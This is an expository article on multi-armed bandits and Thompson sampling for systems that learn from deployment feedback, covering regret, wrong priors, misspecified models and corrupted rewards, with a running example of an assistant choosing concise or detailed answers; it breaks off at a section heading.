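# Learning from deployment feedback when the prior is wrong or the rewards are corrupted

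## What does it mean for a system to learn from its own deployment?

A system learns from its own deployment when it keeps changing its behaviour after release, using signals that its use produces. These signals, called deployment feedback, include ratings, edits that people keep, replies, and whether tasks succeed or fail. They differ from an ordinary training set because the system's choices determine which signals exist. For example, a film service gets no evidence about a film it never recommends.

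Statisticians have worked on the problem since 1933, when William Thompson proposed a way to divide patients between two treatments while a clinical trial was still running. Researchers mostly ignored his method for decades, but then it spread quickly. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) lists Microsoft, Google, LinkedIn and Netflix among the method's users. The theory holds as long as the learner starts from sound beliefs and the feedback is uncorrupted, but a deployed system can't count on either.

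### Two styles of answer and a thumbs-up

Suppose an assistant can answer in two styles, concise or detailed. After each answer, the user either presses thumbs-up, which scores 1, or does nothing, which scores 0. Concise answers get a thumbs-up 60% of the time and detailed answers 70%, but the assistant doesn't know either figure at first.

This is a bandit problem, in which the learner repeatedly chooses among actions, or arms, and sees only the reward of the action it chose. (The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine.) *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this restriction "bandit feedback". For example, when the assistant gives a concise answer, nobody finds out what that user would have thought of a detailed one.

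The gap, written Δ, is the difference in mean reward between the best action and another, here 0.1. Regret adds up what the learner loses by not always playing the best action. Over T rounds it is

Regret(T) = T·μ* − [μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)],

where μ* is the mean reward of the best action and μ(a_t) that of the action played in round t. In the example, regret is simply 0.1 times the number of concise answers. A detailed answer that gets no thumbs-up adds nothing, because regret compares true averages and ignores luck. If regret is linear in T, the average loss per round never goes away. If it is sublinear, the average loss tends to zero, and the learner has in effect found the right style.

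Finding the better style requires trying both, and the obvious greedy rule doesn't reliably do that. A greedy learner estimates each style's success rate and uses the style with the higher estimate. Suppose both estimates start at 1/2, and the first answer is concise and earns a thumbs-up. The concise estimate rises to 2/3 while the detailed one stays at 1/2. The learner now sticks with concise answers for as long as their thumbs-ups outnumber their silences. If the true success rate of concise answers is 60%, there is a one in three chance that this lasts forever. In that case the assistant never writes a detailed answer, and its estimate for detailed answers stays at 1/2 however many users approve of the concise ones.

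Russo and colleagues simulated this trap with three arms that pay off 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. Over ten thousand runs of a thousand rounds each, the greedy learner's average loss per round did not fall to zero, because some runs settled on a poor arm after a lucky start. The failure comes more from missing evidence than from greed itself. *Bandits with Side Observations* (2018) points out that always playing the arm with the best average so far gives bounded regret if the learner sees every arm's reward in every round, but linear regret if it sees only the reward of the arm it played. Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023), in *Bandit Social Learning*, proved that similar failures can occur without a single central learner, when customers read earlier reviews and each pick what looks best to them.

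Sometimes it is rational to stop exploring early. Rothschild showed in 1974 that a learner that discounts future rewards can plan optimally and still settle on the worse of two arms with positive probability. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) cautions against extending this result to learners that don't discount, because the corresponding index rule then learns completely.

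Learners that do explore leave a skewed record, which matters to anyone who later trains on it. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) explains why the averages tend to be too low. If the first few detailed answers do unusually well, the assistant gives more of them and their average drifts back towards 70%. If they do unusually badly, it gives fewer, so the average stays low. *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference* (2026) calculates the size of this downward error for standard algorithms that meet a stability condition. According to *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019), choosing an arm afterwards because it did well, or stopping at a favourable moment, pushes the error upwards. The net error can therefore have either sign, so an analyst cannot simply adjust the average upwards.

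### Posterior sampling, round by round

Thompson sampling, also called posterior sampling, handles exploration by tracking uncertainty. The learner starts with a prior, a set of weights over the possible states of the world. In each round, it draws one hypothesis at random according to its current weights, takes the action that is best under that hypothesis, and uses Bayes' rule to revise the weights into a posterior based on what it observes.

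With thumbs-up data, a Beta(α, β) distribution can represent the system's belief about each style's success rate. Its mean is α/(α+β), and it narrows as α+β grows. Beta(1,1) treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. A thumbs-up adds one to α for the style just used, and silence adds one to β. The belief about the other style does not change.

Here are four rounds with invented draws. The last column gives the probability, before the draw, that the assistant will choose the detailed style.

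| Round | Belief: concise | Belief: detailed | Draws (concise, detailed) | Played | Feedback | Chance of detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beta(1,1) | Beta(1,1) | 0.62, 0.35 | concise | thumbs-up | 0.50 |
| 2 | Beta(2,1) | Beta(1,1) | 0.71, 0.44 | concise | nothing | 0.33 |
| 3 | Beta(2,2) | Beta(1,1) | 0.48, 0.81 | detailed | thumbs-up | 0.50 |
| 4 | Beta(2,2) | Beta(2,1) | 0.55, 0.73 | detailed | thumbs-up | 0.70 |
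| 5 | Beta(2,2) | Beta(3,1) | | | | 0.80 |

In round 2, a greedy learner would certainly have played the concise style. Posterior sampling has a one in three chance of playing the detailed style, because that is the posterior probability that the detailed style is better. In general, it plays each option with the posterior probability that the option is the best, which keeps it from wasting trials. Russo and colleagues give an example with three arms that have succeeded in 600 of 1,000 trials, 400 of 1,000, and 2 of 5. From uniform priors, posterior sampling plays them with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. The second and third arms have the same success rate so far, but only the third has been tried so little that it could still turn out to be the best.

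Optimism is the main alternative. An optimistic learner plays the action with the highest plausible value, usually its average reward so far plus a margin that shrinks as that action is tried more often. The standard version, UCB1 (for "upper confidence bound"), tries each action once and then always plays the one with the highest total. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) explains why this works. An action has a high total either because its rewards have been high, in which case playing it sacrifices little reward, or because the learner has rarely tried it, in which case playing it is informative. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives UCB1's regret as of order √(TK) for K actions over T rounds, up to logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

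### What a correct prior guarantees

*Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling* (Bubeck and Liu, 2013) proves that posterior sampling with K arms and rewards between 0 and 1 has a Bayesian regret of at most 14√(TK) after T rounds, whatever the prior. For some priors, no algorithm can average less than (1/20)√(TK), so only the constant can be improved. For the two-style assistant and a million answers, the bound is about 19,800 lost thumbs-ups, or 0.02 per answer, compared with 100,000 lost by always answering concisely.

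"Whatever the prior" is easy to misread. Bayesian regret is an average over the learner's own random draws, over the luck of the rewards, and over states of the world drawn from the same prior that the learner uses. The theorem therefore covers every prior but assumes that the prior is correct, in the sense that the world really comes from it. It also allows heavy losses in worlds that the prior treats as rare. If one world has a weight of one in a thousand, regret there can be hundreds of times the average without breaking the bound. (In some special cases more is known. Bubeck and Liu mention an earlier result for Beta priors that holds in each fixed world separately.)

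The proof starts from the fact that, under a correct prior, the hypothesis the learner draws has the same distribution as the truth, given the history so far. So for any score computed from the history alone, the action played and the truly best action have the same expected score. Bubeck and Liu use an optimistic estimate as the score, namely an average plus a margin. The expected loss in a round then splits into two parts. The first is the amount by which the best action's true mean exceeds its score, which is rarely large. The second is the amount by which the played action's score exceeds its true mean, which shrinks each time that action is tried. Over T rounds, these add up to at most 6√(TK) and about 7.6√(TK), respectively. With a wrong prior, the two distributions differ, so the proof fails at its first step.

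### Wrong weights, no true hypothesis, false rewards

The learning can go wrong in three ways that people often confuse. Any of them can affect the two-style assistant, and all three would damage it more than they would damage a model trained on a fixed dataset.

A prior can be misspecified even when the truth is among the learner's hypotheses, because the starting weights can be wrong. Suppose an assistant knows from long use that concise answers succeed 60% of the time. Its designers, remembering an older product whose users hated long replies, have set its belief about detailed answers to Beta(1,9), which has a mean of 10% but still allows for the true rate of 70%. Given a fixed dataset of 100 detailed answers with 70 thumbs-ups, the estimate would rise to about 65%, and the bad prior would hardly matter. In deployment, the prior delays the data that would correct it, because the assistant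 tries a detailed answer only when it draws a success rate above 0.6 from that belief. The chance of this is 0.4⁹, or about one in 3,800 per round, so the assistant can expect to wait some 3,800 rounds for its first contrary evidence, losing about 380 thumbs-ups in the meantime.

A wrong prior does less damage when it overestimates the arms than when it underestimates the best one. Russo and colleagues simulated three ads whose click rates came from Beta(1,50), Beta(1,100) and Beta(1,200), but gave the learner uniform priors. This increased regret and slowed learning, but the learner kept trying all the ads because uniform priors greatly overestimate click rates of one or two per cent.

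A model is misspecified when none of its hypotheses matches the true environment, so no reweighting can make it right. A model that does contain the truth is called realizable. Suppose the designers included only two hypotheses about users. Under the "hurried" hypothesis, concise answers succeed 60% of the time and detailed ones 30%. Under the "thorough" hypothesis, the figures are 30% and 70%. The true figures are 60% and 70%, which neither hypothesis matches. The misspecification error, written ε, is the largest difference between the true mean rewards and those of the best hypothesis in the model. Here it is 0.3, the amount by which the thorough hypothesis underestimates the success rate of concise answers.

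On a fixed dataset with equal numbers of both styles, this false model would still lead to a good decision. With enough data, Bayesian updating converges on the hypothesis with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. KL divergence measures how badly one probability distribution predicts data drawn from another. Here the closest hypothesis is the thorough one, under which detailed answers are best.

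This can fail when the assistant collects its own data. Concise answers succeed 60% of the time, just as the hurried hypothesis predicts. Each thumbs-up for a concise answer doubles the odds of "hurried" over "thorough", and each silence multiplies them by 4/7. Five concise answers with three thumbs-ups raise the belief in "hurried" from 50% to 72%. The assistant then becomes more likely to give concise answers, which produce more of the same evidence. A few early detailed answers could have moved its belief just as strongly toward "thorough". *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) describes a firm with the same problem. The firm chooses between a high and a low price using two demand models, and the price each model recommends produces data that seem to confirm that model. The firm can lock into one pricing rule forever, possibly the wrong one,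 and more data don't help because they all come from the price already chosen.

False rewards, finally, can defeat a learner whose prior and model are both perfectly good. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, take click fraud as their main example: a bot searches again and again for terms that bring up a competitor's ad and never clicks on it, so that the ad looks worthless. Malice isn't required. A restaurant can collect bad reviews because of building work next door. The corruption level C is the total amount by which an adversary changes the rewards over all rounds, where each round counts for the largest change made to any arm. (Some papers count altered rounds instead.)

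Suppose the first ten people to receive a detailed answer have agreed to withhold their thumbs-ups. About seven of them would otherwise have given one, so if the tampering is confined to those rounds, C is about 7. In a fixed dataset of 1,000 detailed answers, seven altered ratings lower the average from 70% to 69.3%, still well above the known 60% for concise answers. But a deployed assistant that began with a uniform belief about detailed answers now holds Beta(1,11), and will draw a value above 60% only about once in 24,000 rounds. To the assistant, this is indistinguishable from a wrong prior, because it would hold the same belief if its designers had started it at Beta(1,11) and no one had tampered with the ratings.

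Posterior sampling eventually returns to the detailed style, but Lykouris and colleagues point out that some standard algorithms never do. Active arm elimination, for example, plays all arms in rotation and permanently drops an arm once its results fall clearly below another's. An adversary who corrupts a number of early rounds proportional to log T can get the best arm dropped, which makes regret linear in T. Other algorithms tolerate corruption, but their regret guarantees weaken as the amount of corruption, C, grows.

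### The case for learning after release

In *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) make the case for letting a released system learn. They criticise what they call the train-then-fix paradigm, in which developers train a system, freeze it, and retrain it only when its performance has slipped. Their argument concerns "measurable deployment", where the system lacks the resources to represent or reach an optimal policy but a reward signal is still available after release. In that setting, they argue, the best agent never stops learning. They exempt a checkers engine that has solved the game, since it has nothing left to learn.

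Their reason is that the world keeps changing after release, in four ways. The system's own actions change its surroundings, as when recommendations alter people's tastes. Conditions also shift for outside reasons, such as seasons or worn machinery. The people in charge change their goals. And situations arise that no finite training run contained. The simple bandit model doesn't cover these changes because it assumes fixed success rates. The changes also weaken one of the attractions of posterior sampling, which is that the learner almost stops exploring once its estimates are nearly certain. Russo and colleagues note that a learner in a drifting environment should never stop exploring, and that no algorithm can then guarantee regret that vanishes with time.

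Behdin and colleagues cite two commercial systems as evidence. Cursor Tab, which suggests code edits to programmers, handles over 400 million requests a day and takes one and a half to two hours to deploy a model, collect data and produce an updated one. It reportedly made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. In 2021, Lyft began updating its matching of drivers and riders from live outcomes, which brought in over $30 million a year in extra revenue. These are real gains, and Lyft's engineers tested theirs by alternating between policies in production. But Cursor's system is trained for something close to acceptance, so a higher acceptance rate shows that the learning works but doesn't show that the code is better.

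A critic could reply that developers can test a frozen system thoroughly before release, and that no later campaign of false ratings will change what it does. Behdin and colleagues answer that a fixed policy in a changing world either degrades, perhaps unsafely, or needs people to intervene, which carries its own risks. This addresses drift but not false feedback. Elsewhere in the paper, they limit their claim to settings in which the evaluative signal "exists and can be trusted". That limit matters because the critic doubts that the signal can be trusted.

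In the two-style example, the choice between freezing the assistant and letting it learn depends on what the developers knew at release, and few developers know whether they have shipped the better style. An assistant frozen on detailed answers has no regret, and learning could only make it worse. One frozen on concise answers loses 0.1 in every round, so a learner may do better even with some tampering.

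Freezing a system protects it only until its next version. A company that retrains twice a year on logged thumbs-ups has the same feedback loop with a longer delay. Between collecting ratings and retraining, language-model developers often train a reward model, which predicts how good an output is and supplies the reward for further training. A false rating in the reward model's training data can affect the scores of many answers besides the one the user rated. One advantage of the delay is that someone can check the records before the system learns from them.

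## How much does a wrong prior cost when the truth is still among the hypotheses?

A wrong prior does limited harm in the long run if the true environment is among the learner's hypotheses, because enough data will override almost any starting weights. But this can take a long time. The assistant that began with Beta(1,9) for detailed answers went about 3,800 rounds before its first piece of contrary evidence. With a stronger prior, that evidence might not have arrived while the product was still on the market. The harm depends mostly on how much weight the prior gives the truth and how many rounds the system runs.

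### The weight on the truth

In *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, Liu and Li (2015) studied regret in one fixed world rather than averaged over the prior. They considered two actions and two hypotheses, one of them true. If the prior gives the true hypothesis a weight of p, worst-case regret over T rounds grows like √(T/p) when p is small and like √((1−p)T) when p is close to 1. Ignoring constants, worst-case regret over a million rounds is about 10,000 when p is 0.01 and about 100 when p is 0.99.

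They also construct problems in which posterior sampling loses this much. Suppose an old action succeeds half the time under both hypotheses, and a new action succeeds with probability 1/2 + Δ under the true hypothesis and 1/2 − Δ under the false one. The learner tries the new action only when it draws the true hypothesis, which at first happens about once every 1/p rounds. In the other rounds it plays the old action and learns nothing, because both hypotheses predict the same results for that action.

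Telling the hypotheses apart takes around 1/Δ² trials of the new action, which means around 1/(pΔ²) rounds, and the learner loses about Δ in each round. For a given T, the total loss is worst when the gap is just small enough that the learner needs all T rounds to tell the hypotheses apart. Setting 1/(pΔ²) equal to T gives Δ = 1/√(pT), and losing that much in each of T rounds adds up to √(T/p).

When the prior favours the truth, the loss comes from unnecessary trials of the new action. Here the old action is better, and the learner tries the new one only when it draws the false hypothesis, which happens in a fraction 1−p of rounds. The same reasoning gives a loss of √((1−p)T).

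Liu and Li conclude that posterior sampling can explore too little. It explores in proportion to the uncertainty in its posterior, so a learner that is confident but wrong is slow to gather the evidence that would correct it.

They also prove that if the truth is among the hypotheses, the reciprocal of its weight stays the same on average, whatever actions the learner picks, which limits the damage. Suppose the assistant knows that concise answers succeed 60% of the time. It gives a weight of 0.01 to the true hypothesis, that detailed answers succeed 70% of the time, and 0.99 to a false one that puts them at 50%. At first it waits 100 rounds, on average, to write a detailed answer. If that answer earns a thumbs-up, the weight on the truth rises to about 1/72. If it doesn't, the weight falls to 1/166. The average wait for the next detailed answer is therefore 0.7 × 72 + 0.3 × 166, which is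 again about 100 rounds.

The average wait stays at 100 rounds however many detailed answers the assistant has already written. In most runs the evidence builds up and the wait shrinks to about one round, but a few unlucky runs have waits long enough to keep the average at 100. By a standard inequality, the chance that the weight on the truth ever falls to a tenth of its starting value is at most one in ten. So a learner whose model contains the truth may be slow to find it, but bad luck seldom moves the learner much further from the truth.

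The upper bounds cover only two hypotheses and require that no single reward can shift the odds between them by more than a fixed factor. For larger sets, Liu and Li could only divide a bound on Bayesian regret by p. With p = 0.001, that multiplies the bound by 1,000, whereas the two-hypothesis result multiplies it by about 32. They conjectured that the smaller multiplier holds more generally. EXP4, a standard non-Bayesian algorithm that keeps weights on a panel of "experts", has a regret bound that depends on its starting weights in nearly the same way.

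For an ordinary Beta prior, it makes more sense to treat p in √(T/p) as the prior weight near the truth than as the weight on the exact truth. Beta(1,1) gives zero weight to any exact success rate, so the literal reading would make √(T/p) infinite for a uniform prior, yet uniform priors work well in practice. They work because evidence for one success rate also supports nearby rates: a run of thumbs-ups that favours 65% also favours 70%. Liu and Li don't assume that hypotheses are related in this way.

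### Short runs

Long-run guarantees are little help to a news site that gets ten chances to recommend an article before a new visitor leaves. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, used this sort of case to motivate a bound for short runs. They compare two copies of posterior sampling in worlds that come from the true prior. One copy starts from the true prior and the other from a wrong one. Their expected total rewards differ by at most

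2T² · TV · B,

where B is the range of the mean rewards and TV is the total-variation distance between the two priors, meaning the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. TV is 0 for identical priors and 1 for priors with no overlap.

The bound has one factor of T because the wrong prior can change the learner's choice in any of the T rounds, and a second because a changed choice changes what the learner sees, which can affect every later round. With TV = 0.001 and B = 1, the bound grows as follows.

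| Rounds | Bound on the loss | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 10 |
| 100 | 20 | 100 |
| 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |

From 500 rounds onwards the bound is useless, because no learner can lose more than 1 per round anyway.

Simchowitz and colleagues prove a matching lower bound, up to constants, for the worst pairs of priors, so a better proof wouldn't remove the square. This is consistent with data eventually outweighing the prior, since the quadratic growth has to stop once the loss reaches its ceiling. The loss may also grow more slowly for particular families of priors. The paper leaves open whether the square is necessary for Gaussian priors that treat the arms as independent, a case that earlier work had studied.

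A TV distance of 0.001 is also very small. If success rates really are uniform and the designers choose Beta(1,9), the TV distance is about 0.68 and the bound exceeds the largest possible loss from the first round onward. The result is therefore most useful when someone has estimated the prior from a lot of data. Simchowitz and colleagues consider a system that faces many related tasks, such as serving a long series of new users. It explores during the early tasks to estimate the prior, then runs posterior sampling with that estimate on the later ones.

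The bound also depends on how posterior sampling chooses actions. It acts on a single random draw from the posterior, so a small change in the posterior changes the probabilities of its actions only slightly. Simchowitz and colleagues contrast it with a rule that always plays a particular arm if the prior gives that arm any chance of being best. An arbitrarily small change to the prior can change every action that rule takes.

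### Too pessimistic or too wide

*Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (Cai, Namkoong and colleagues, 2024) is mainly about using sequence models as priors, but an appendix uses a simple bandit example to show how badly a pessimistic prior can perform. The learner chooses between a safe arm, which it knows succeeds half the time, and a risky arm. The risky arm is equally likely to have a success rate of 75% or 25%, but the learner's prior gives the 75% rate a probability of only 1/T².

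The learner plays the risky arm only in rounds when it draws the 75% rate. If T is 1,000, the chance of this is one in a million per round, and at most one in a thousand over the whole run. The risky arm is better in half of all worlds, and in those worlds the learner loses 0.25 in nearly every round. Averaged over both kinds of world, it loses about 0.125 per round, or 125 in total. A longer run doesn't lower the average loss per round, because the prior becomes more extreme as T grows.

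The same danger appears in the formula √(T/p), which equals T, or linear regret, when p is 1/T. This suggests that, roughly, a hypothesis needs a weight well above 1/T for the learner to discover within T rounds that it is true. An overconfident designer can give the truth a weight as small as 1/T² without meaning to. Suppose the designer describes the risky arm's success rate by a normal curve centred on 25%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. That looks like a reasonable summary of past data, but it gives rates above 50% a probability of about one in 3.5 million.

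Cai and colleagues offer the example as evidence that a wrong prior can have permanent effects. Their general bound on average regret per round has one part that shrinks as T grows and a second part that doesn't shrink and depends on the KL divergence between the true prior and the learner's. The example shows that the loss can persist, but it provides little evidence of how accurate the bound is, because with two arms and 1,000 rounds the second part alone is larger than 1, the most a learner can lose in a round.

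A prior that is too wide costs less, because the learner keeps trying things and the results correct it. Zhu, Duchi and Van Roy (2026), in *Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit*, put a figure on the price of starting with great uncertainty. In their setting, d numbers describe each action, and its expected reward is a weighted sum of those numbers. The learner doesn't know the weights and starts with a Gaussian prior over them. Up to logarithmic factors, the Bayesian regret of posterior sampling is at most

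σd√T + dr√V,

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, r is the greatest length of an action's vector of numbers, and V is the sum of the prior variances of the weights.

The width of the prior affects only the second term, which doesn't grow with T apart from logarithmic factors. For ten weights, each with a prior standard deviation of 10, and with σ and r both equal to 1, the first term after 10,000 rounds is 1,000 and the second is about 316. Doubling the prior standard deviation raises the second term to about 632 and doesn't change the first. An earlier bound multiplied the two effects, giving more than 31,000 for the original prior. Zhu and colleagues also show that, for many Gaussian priors, no algorithm can avoid the start-up loss. Each action gives information about only one direction in the space of weights, so the learner needs at least d rounds to learn about all d directions.

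This theorem assumes that the wide prior is correct, meaning that the weights really are drawn from it. Zhu and colleagues list this assumption among their limitations. Russo and colleagues' simulation with three ads is more direct evidence about a prior that is wider than it should be. In that simulation, uniform priors slowed learning but did not stop it.

### Dogmatic priors

In reinforcement learning problems more general than bandits, an action changes the situation the learner faces next as well as what the learner knows. For such problems with S states, A actions and N episodes of H steps each, Goo and Hong (2026) prove in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* that posterior sampling has a Bayesian regret of order √(SAH³N), up to logarithmic factors and a smaller start-up term. No algorithm can improve on that rate for every prior.

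Their theorem places no restriction on the prior, not even that it put weight near the true environment. But like Bubeck and Liu's result for bandits, it assumes that the environment is drawn from that prior, and a prior can do much more harm in one particular environment.

The most extreme example comes from the theory of general agents, where the hypotheses include every computable environment. A Bayes-optimal agent takes the action with the highest expected future reward under its current beliefs. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that some priors keep such an agent from ever exploring, even though they give some weight to every computable environment.

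Leike and Hutter show how to construct what they call a dogmatic prior for any computable policy, however foolish. The prior puts most of its weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but never gives reward again once the agent departs from it. The agent sticks to the policy as long as it expects at least a little reward from doing so. While it does, its experience can't contradict the belief that departing would end all reward, because it never tests that belief.

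A small example shows how posterior sampling differs from Bayes-optimal behaviour. Suppose that staying put gives a reward of 0.1 per round, while leaving is irreversible and leads either to a trap that gives 0 per round forever or to a prize that gives 1 per round forever. If the prior probability of the trap is 0.95, leaving has an expected reward of only 0.05 per round, so a Bayes-optimal agent stays and never learns what lies outside. A posterior sampler draws the prize hypothesis one time in twenty, so it soon leaves. Its randomness overcomes the bad prior if the prize is real, but if the trap is real, it permanently loses the 0.1 per round it would have received by staying.

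Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) proved in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* that posterior sampling eventually overcomes such priors, in a particular sense. They assume that the set of hypotheses is countable, that the prior gives the truth positive weight, and that the learner follows each sampled hypothesis long enough to cover most of the future reward it cares about before sampling again. Under these conditions, the expected difference between the value of the learner's policy and that of the best policy available from its current position tends to zero, even if the environment is very complicated or contains traps.

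This result is weaker than it first appears because optimality is judged "from its current position", so a learner that has fallen into a trap counts as optimal once no policy could do better. To show that regret is sublinear, Leike and colleagues also need to assume that the environment lets an agent recover from its mistakes and that the agent's discounting of future rewards meets some conditions. The theorem also gives no bound on how long any of this takes. A prior weight of one in a trillion satisfies its assumptions, but a deployed system with that prior could easily be retired before it drew the true hypothesis even once.

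### When exact updating isn't enough

The priors discussed so far were clearly lopsided, but when there are many unknown quantities, even a prior that looks harmless can mislead a learner that updates it perfectly. *On Worst-case Regret of Linear Thompson Sampling* (Hamidi and Bayati, 2020) constructs cases, in the same linear setting that Zhu and colleagues studied, where posterior sampling has linear regret for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of unknown weights.

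One example has only three actions and 4,800 unknown weights. The learner's prior gives each weight a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but the weights actually average 0.5. The first action does nothing and has a reward of 0. The second subtracts the sum of the first third of the weights, divided by 40, so its true value is about −20. The third subtracts that same third and adds the other two thirds, also divided by 40, so its true value is about +20.

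With probability 1/4, the learner starts with the second action and sees a reward of about −20. Its prior makes it attribute half of this to noise, so it now estimates the second action's reward at −10. Its estimate for the third action also falls to −10, because the two actions share a third of the weights and the learner has seen no evidence about the rest. It would try the third action only if it drew a value more than six standard deviations above its estimate, which has a less than one in a billion chance of happening each round. Doing nothing seems better but produces no information that could correct the estimates, so the learner goes on losing about 20 per round.

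This learner applied Bayes' rule correctly, and the truth was among its hypotheses. Each weight was only half a standard deviation from its prior mean, but the errors were all in the same direction, so they added up across the thousands of weights that make up an action's value. The random part of a posterior draw has no consistent direction, so it mostly cancels out and is too small to offset the total error.

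Better data can cause the same failure. Suppose the learner expects noisy rewards but the rewards contain no noise. (Strictly, a wrong noise level is a false model, not just a wrong prior.) The learner observes each of two weights once, then observes whichever seems higher again. Because it expects noise, its first estimates are only half the true values, and the second observation moves the chosen estimate to two thirds of its true value. The chosen weights are more often positive, so the second observation raises the estimates on average. If the noise were as large as the learner expected, the chosen weight's first observation would tend to be too high, which would cancel this effect exactly. Without noise, a small bias accumulates over many pairs of weights, and a later action that runs against the bias looks hopeless even when it is the best available.

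The usual remedy is posterior inflation, in which the learner widens its posterior before drawing from it. Existing worst-case guarantees rely on multiplying the standard deviation by about √d, or roughly 69 for 4,800 weights. In the three-action example, the learner's draws for the third action would then vary enough that it would soon try that action. But inflation also adds exploration in every problem, including those where the prior was fine. With inflation, the guaranteed regret is of order d√(dT), compared with d√T for optimistic algorithms.

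Hamidi and Bayati show that much less inflation is enough if the best action varies sufficiently from round to round and the learner's uncertainty isn't concentrated in a few directions. In a simulation with 50 weights, they tested a version that inflated by a factor of 5 while its uncertainty was well spread, and by the full amount otherwise. It performed much closer to plain posterior sampling than to the fully inflated version. They also warn that a competitor who knew more about the true weights could keep the learner stuck by influencing which actions it gets to choose from. The standard optimistic algorithm for this setting doesn't have either weakness.

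A learner sometimes does better by using the wrong formula. Zhang and Combes (2024), in *Thompson Sampling For Combinatorial Bandits*, studied problems where the learner picks up to m items in each round and sees the result for each one, as a delivery firm might when it chooses a route of many streets. They compared two learners on problems where each item either succeeds or fails. One starts from Beta priors and uses the correct formula for success-or-failure data. The other starts from a flat prior and wrongly treats the data as Gaussian. In some problems, the second learner does exponentially better. Zhang and Combes call this the mismatched sampling paradox.

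In an invented example, a learner knows that one set of 400 items succeeds 60% of the time. A second set of 400, which it has not tried, succeeds 70% of the time. The learner gives each untried item an independent Beta(1,1) prior, which is uniform between 0 and 100%. Under this prior, the average success rate of the second set has a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of only 1.4 percentage points, so the chance that it exceeds 60% is less than one in a hundred billion. Although the prior is vague about each item, it practically rules out the possibility that the second set is better than the first.

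The Gaussian learner begins by trying every item once and has no prior pulling its estimates towards 50%, so it starts with an estimate close to 70%. Trying every item once would also help the Beta learner, but would raise its estimate for the second set to only about 57%. At first, it would typically return to that set in less than 1% of rounds.

Zhang and Combes quote an earlier lower bound for one such problem. With m = 400 and a gap of 1 between the best set and the next, it implies that posterior sampling loses an average of at least a quarter of the gap per round for several million rounds. Their own algorithm uses the Gaussian formula and widens the draws somewhat. They prove that its initial loss grows only polynomially with m, and report that it beat the Beta versions by several orders of magnitude in experiments. Their proof covers the widened version, so the result is partly due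 to the added exploration.

The paradox is consistent with the optimality theorems for Bayesian regret. If success rates really came from independent uniform distributions, a set of 400 items averaging 70% would practically never occur, and failing on it would barely affect the average regret. In real products such sets are quite likely, because item qualities are often correlated. For example, a route through a quiet district may have hundreds of fast streets. The mistake was treating the items as independent, and checking each item's prior separately doesn't reveal it.

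### Old data in place of a prior

Companies often have logs from an earlier product or a different group of users, which are more concrete than a prior. *Transfer Learning in Bandits from Unknown Adaptive Policies* (Prevost, Mathieu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a learner that starts with such logs without knowing how the earlier system chose its actions. The algorithm is optimistic and doesn't use posterior sampling, but it faces the same problem of misleading starting information. For each arm, the designers must state a margin L, the largest difference they think there could be between its present mean and its mean in the logs.

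If the margins are right, regret grows only with the logarithm of T, and the logs reduce it further wherever they are clear enough to rule out a bad arm. The guarantee still holds if an arm is worse than its logs indicate by more than L, because the learner will try the arm and observe its low rewards. But it can fail if an arm has become better than its logs indicate by more than L.

Prevost and colleagues prove that there are then three regimes, which the two-style assistant roughly illustrates. Suppose the old logs show detailed answers succeeding 50% of the time, while the true rates are now 70% for detailed answers and 60% for concise ones. A margin of 25 points puts a ceiling of 75% on detailed answers, which is above their true rate, so the logs can only help. A margin of 15 points lowers the ceiling to 65%, which is below their true rate but still above the rate for concise answers,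 so regret remains logarithmic with a worse constant. A margin of 5 points lowers the ceiling to 55%, below the rate for concise answers, and logarithmic regret is no longer guaranteed.

The influence of a fixed prior fades as the number of rounds, T, grows, but the influence of old data need not. Prevost and colleagues let the size of the logs increase with T because a company may have as many past observations as future rounds. Large but misleading logs can then hold back a learner for as long as it runs. Someone also has to supply the margin, a limit on how far the old environment differs from the new one, and Prevost and colleagues cite an earlier impossibility result for learners with no known limit. Their simulations show benefits from using historical data, but choosing a safe margin requires knowledge about the new users that the logs can't provide.

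## What happens to posterior sampling when every hypothesis is false?

A learner with a wrong prior can recover because evidence moves its beliefs towards the true hypothesis. This can't happen if every hypothesis is false. Bayes' rule still raises the weight of whichever hypothesis best predicted the latest observation, so the learner's final beliefs depend on which observations it makes. With posterior sampling, those observations also depend on the learner's beliefs.

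### Beliefs on fixed data

The simplest case is a learner that only observes. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that as data accumulate from a fixed source, the posterior becomes confined to the hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved a similar result for models that no finite list of parameters can describe.

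Usually one hypothesis is closest to the truth, and beliefs settle on it. But Berk also showed that when several hypotheses tie for closest, beliefs need not settle. Suppose a coin is fair and the only hypotheses are that it lands heads 25% or 75% of the time. Each head triples the odds in favour of 75%, and each tail divides them by three. The odds therefore move up and down at random. The learner becomes almost certain of one hypothesis, then much later almost certain of the other, and keeps switching forever.

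Even when beliefs do settle, the hypothesis that predicts the data best needn't be the one that earns the learner the most reward.

### When actions choose the data

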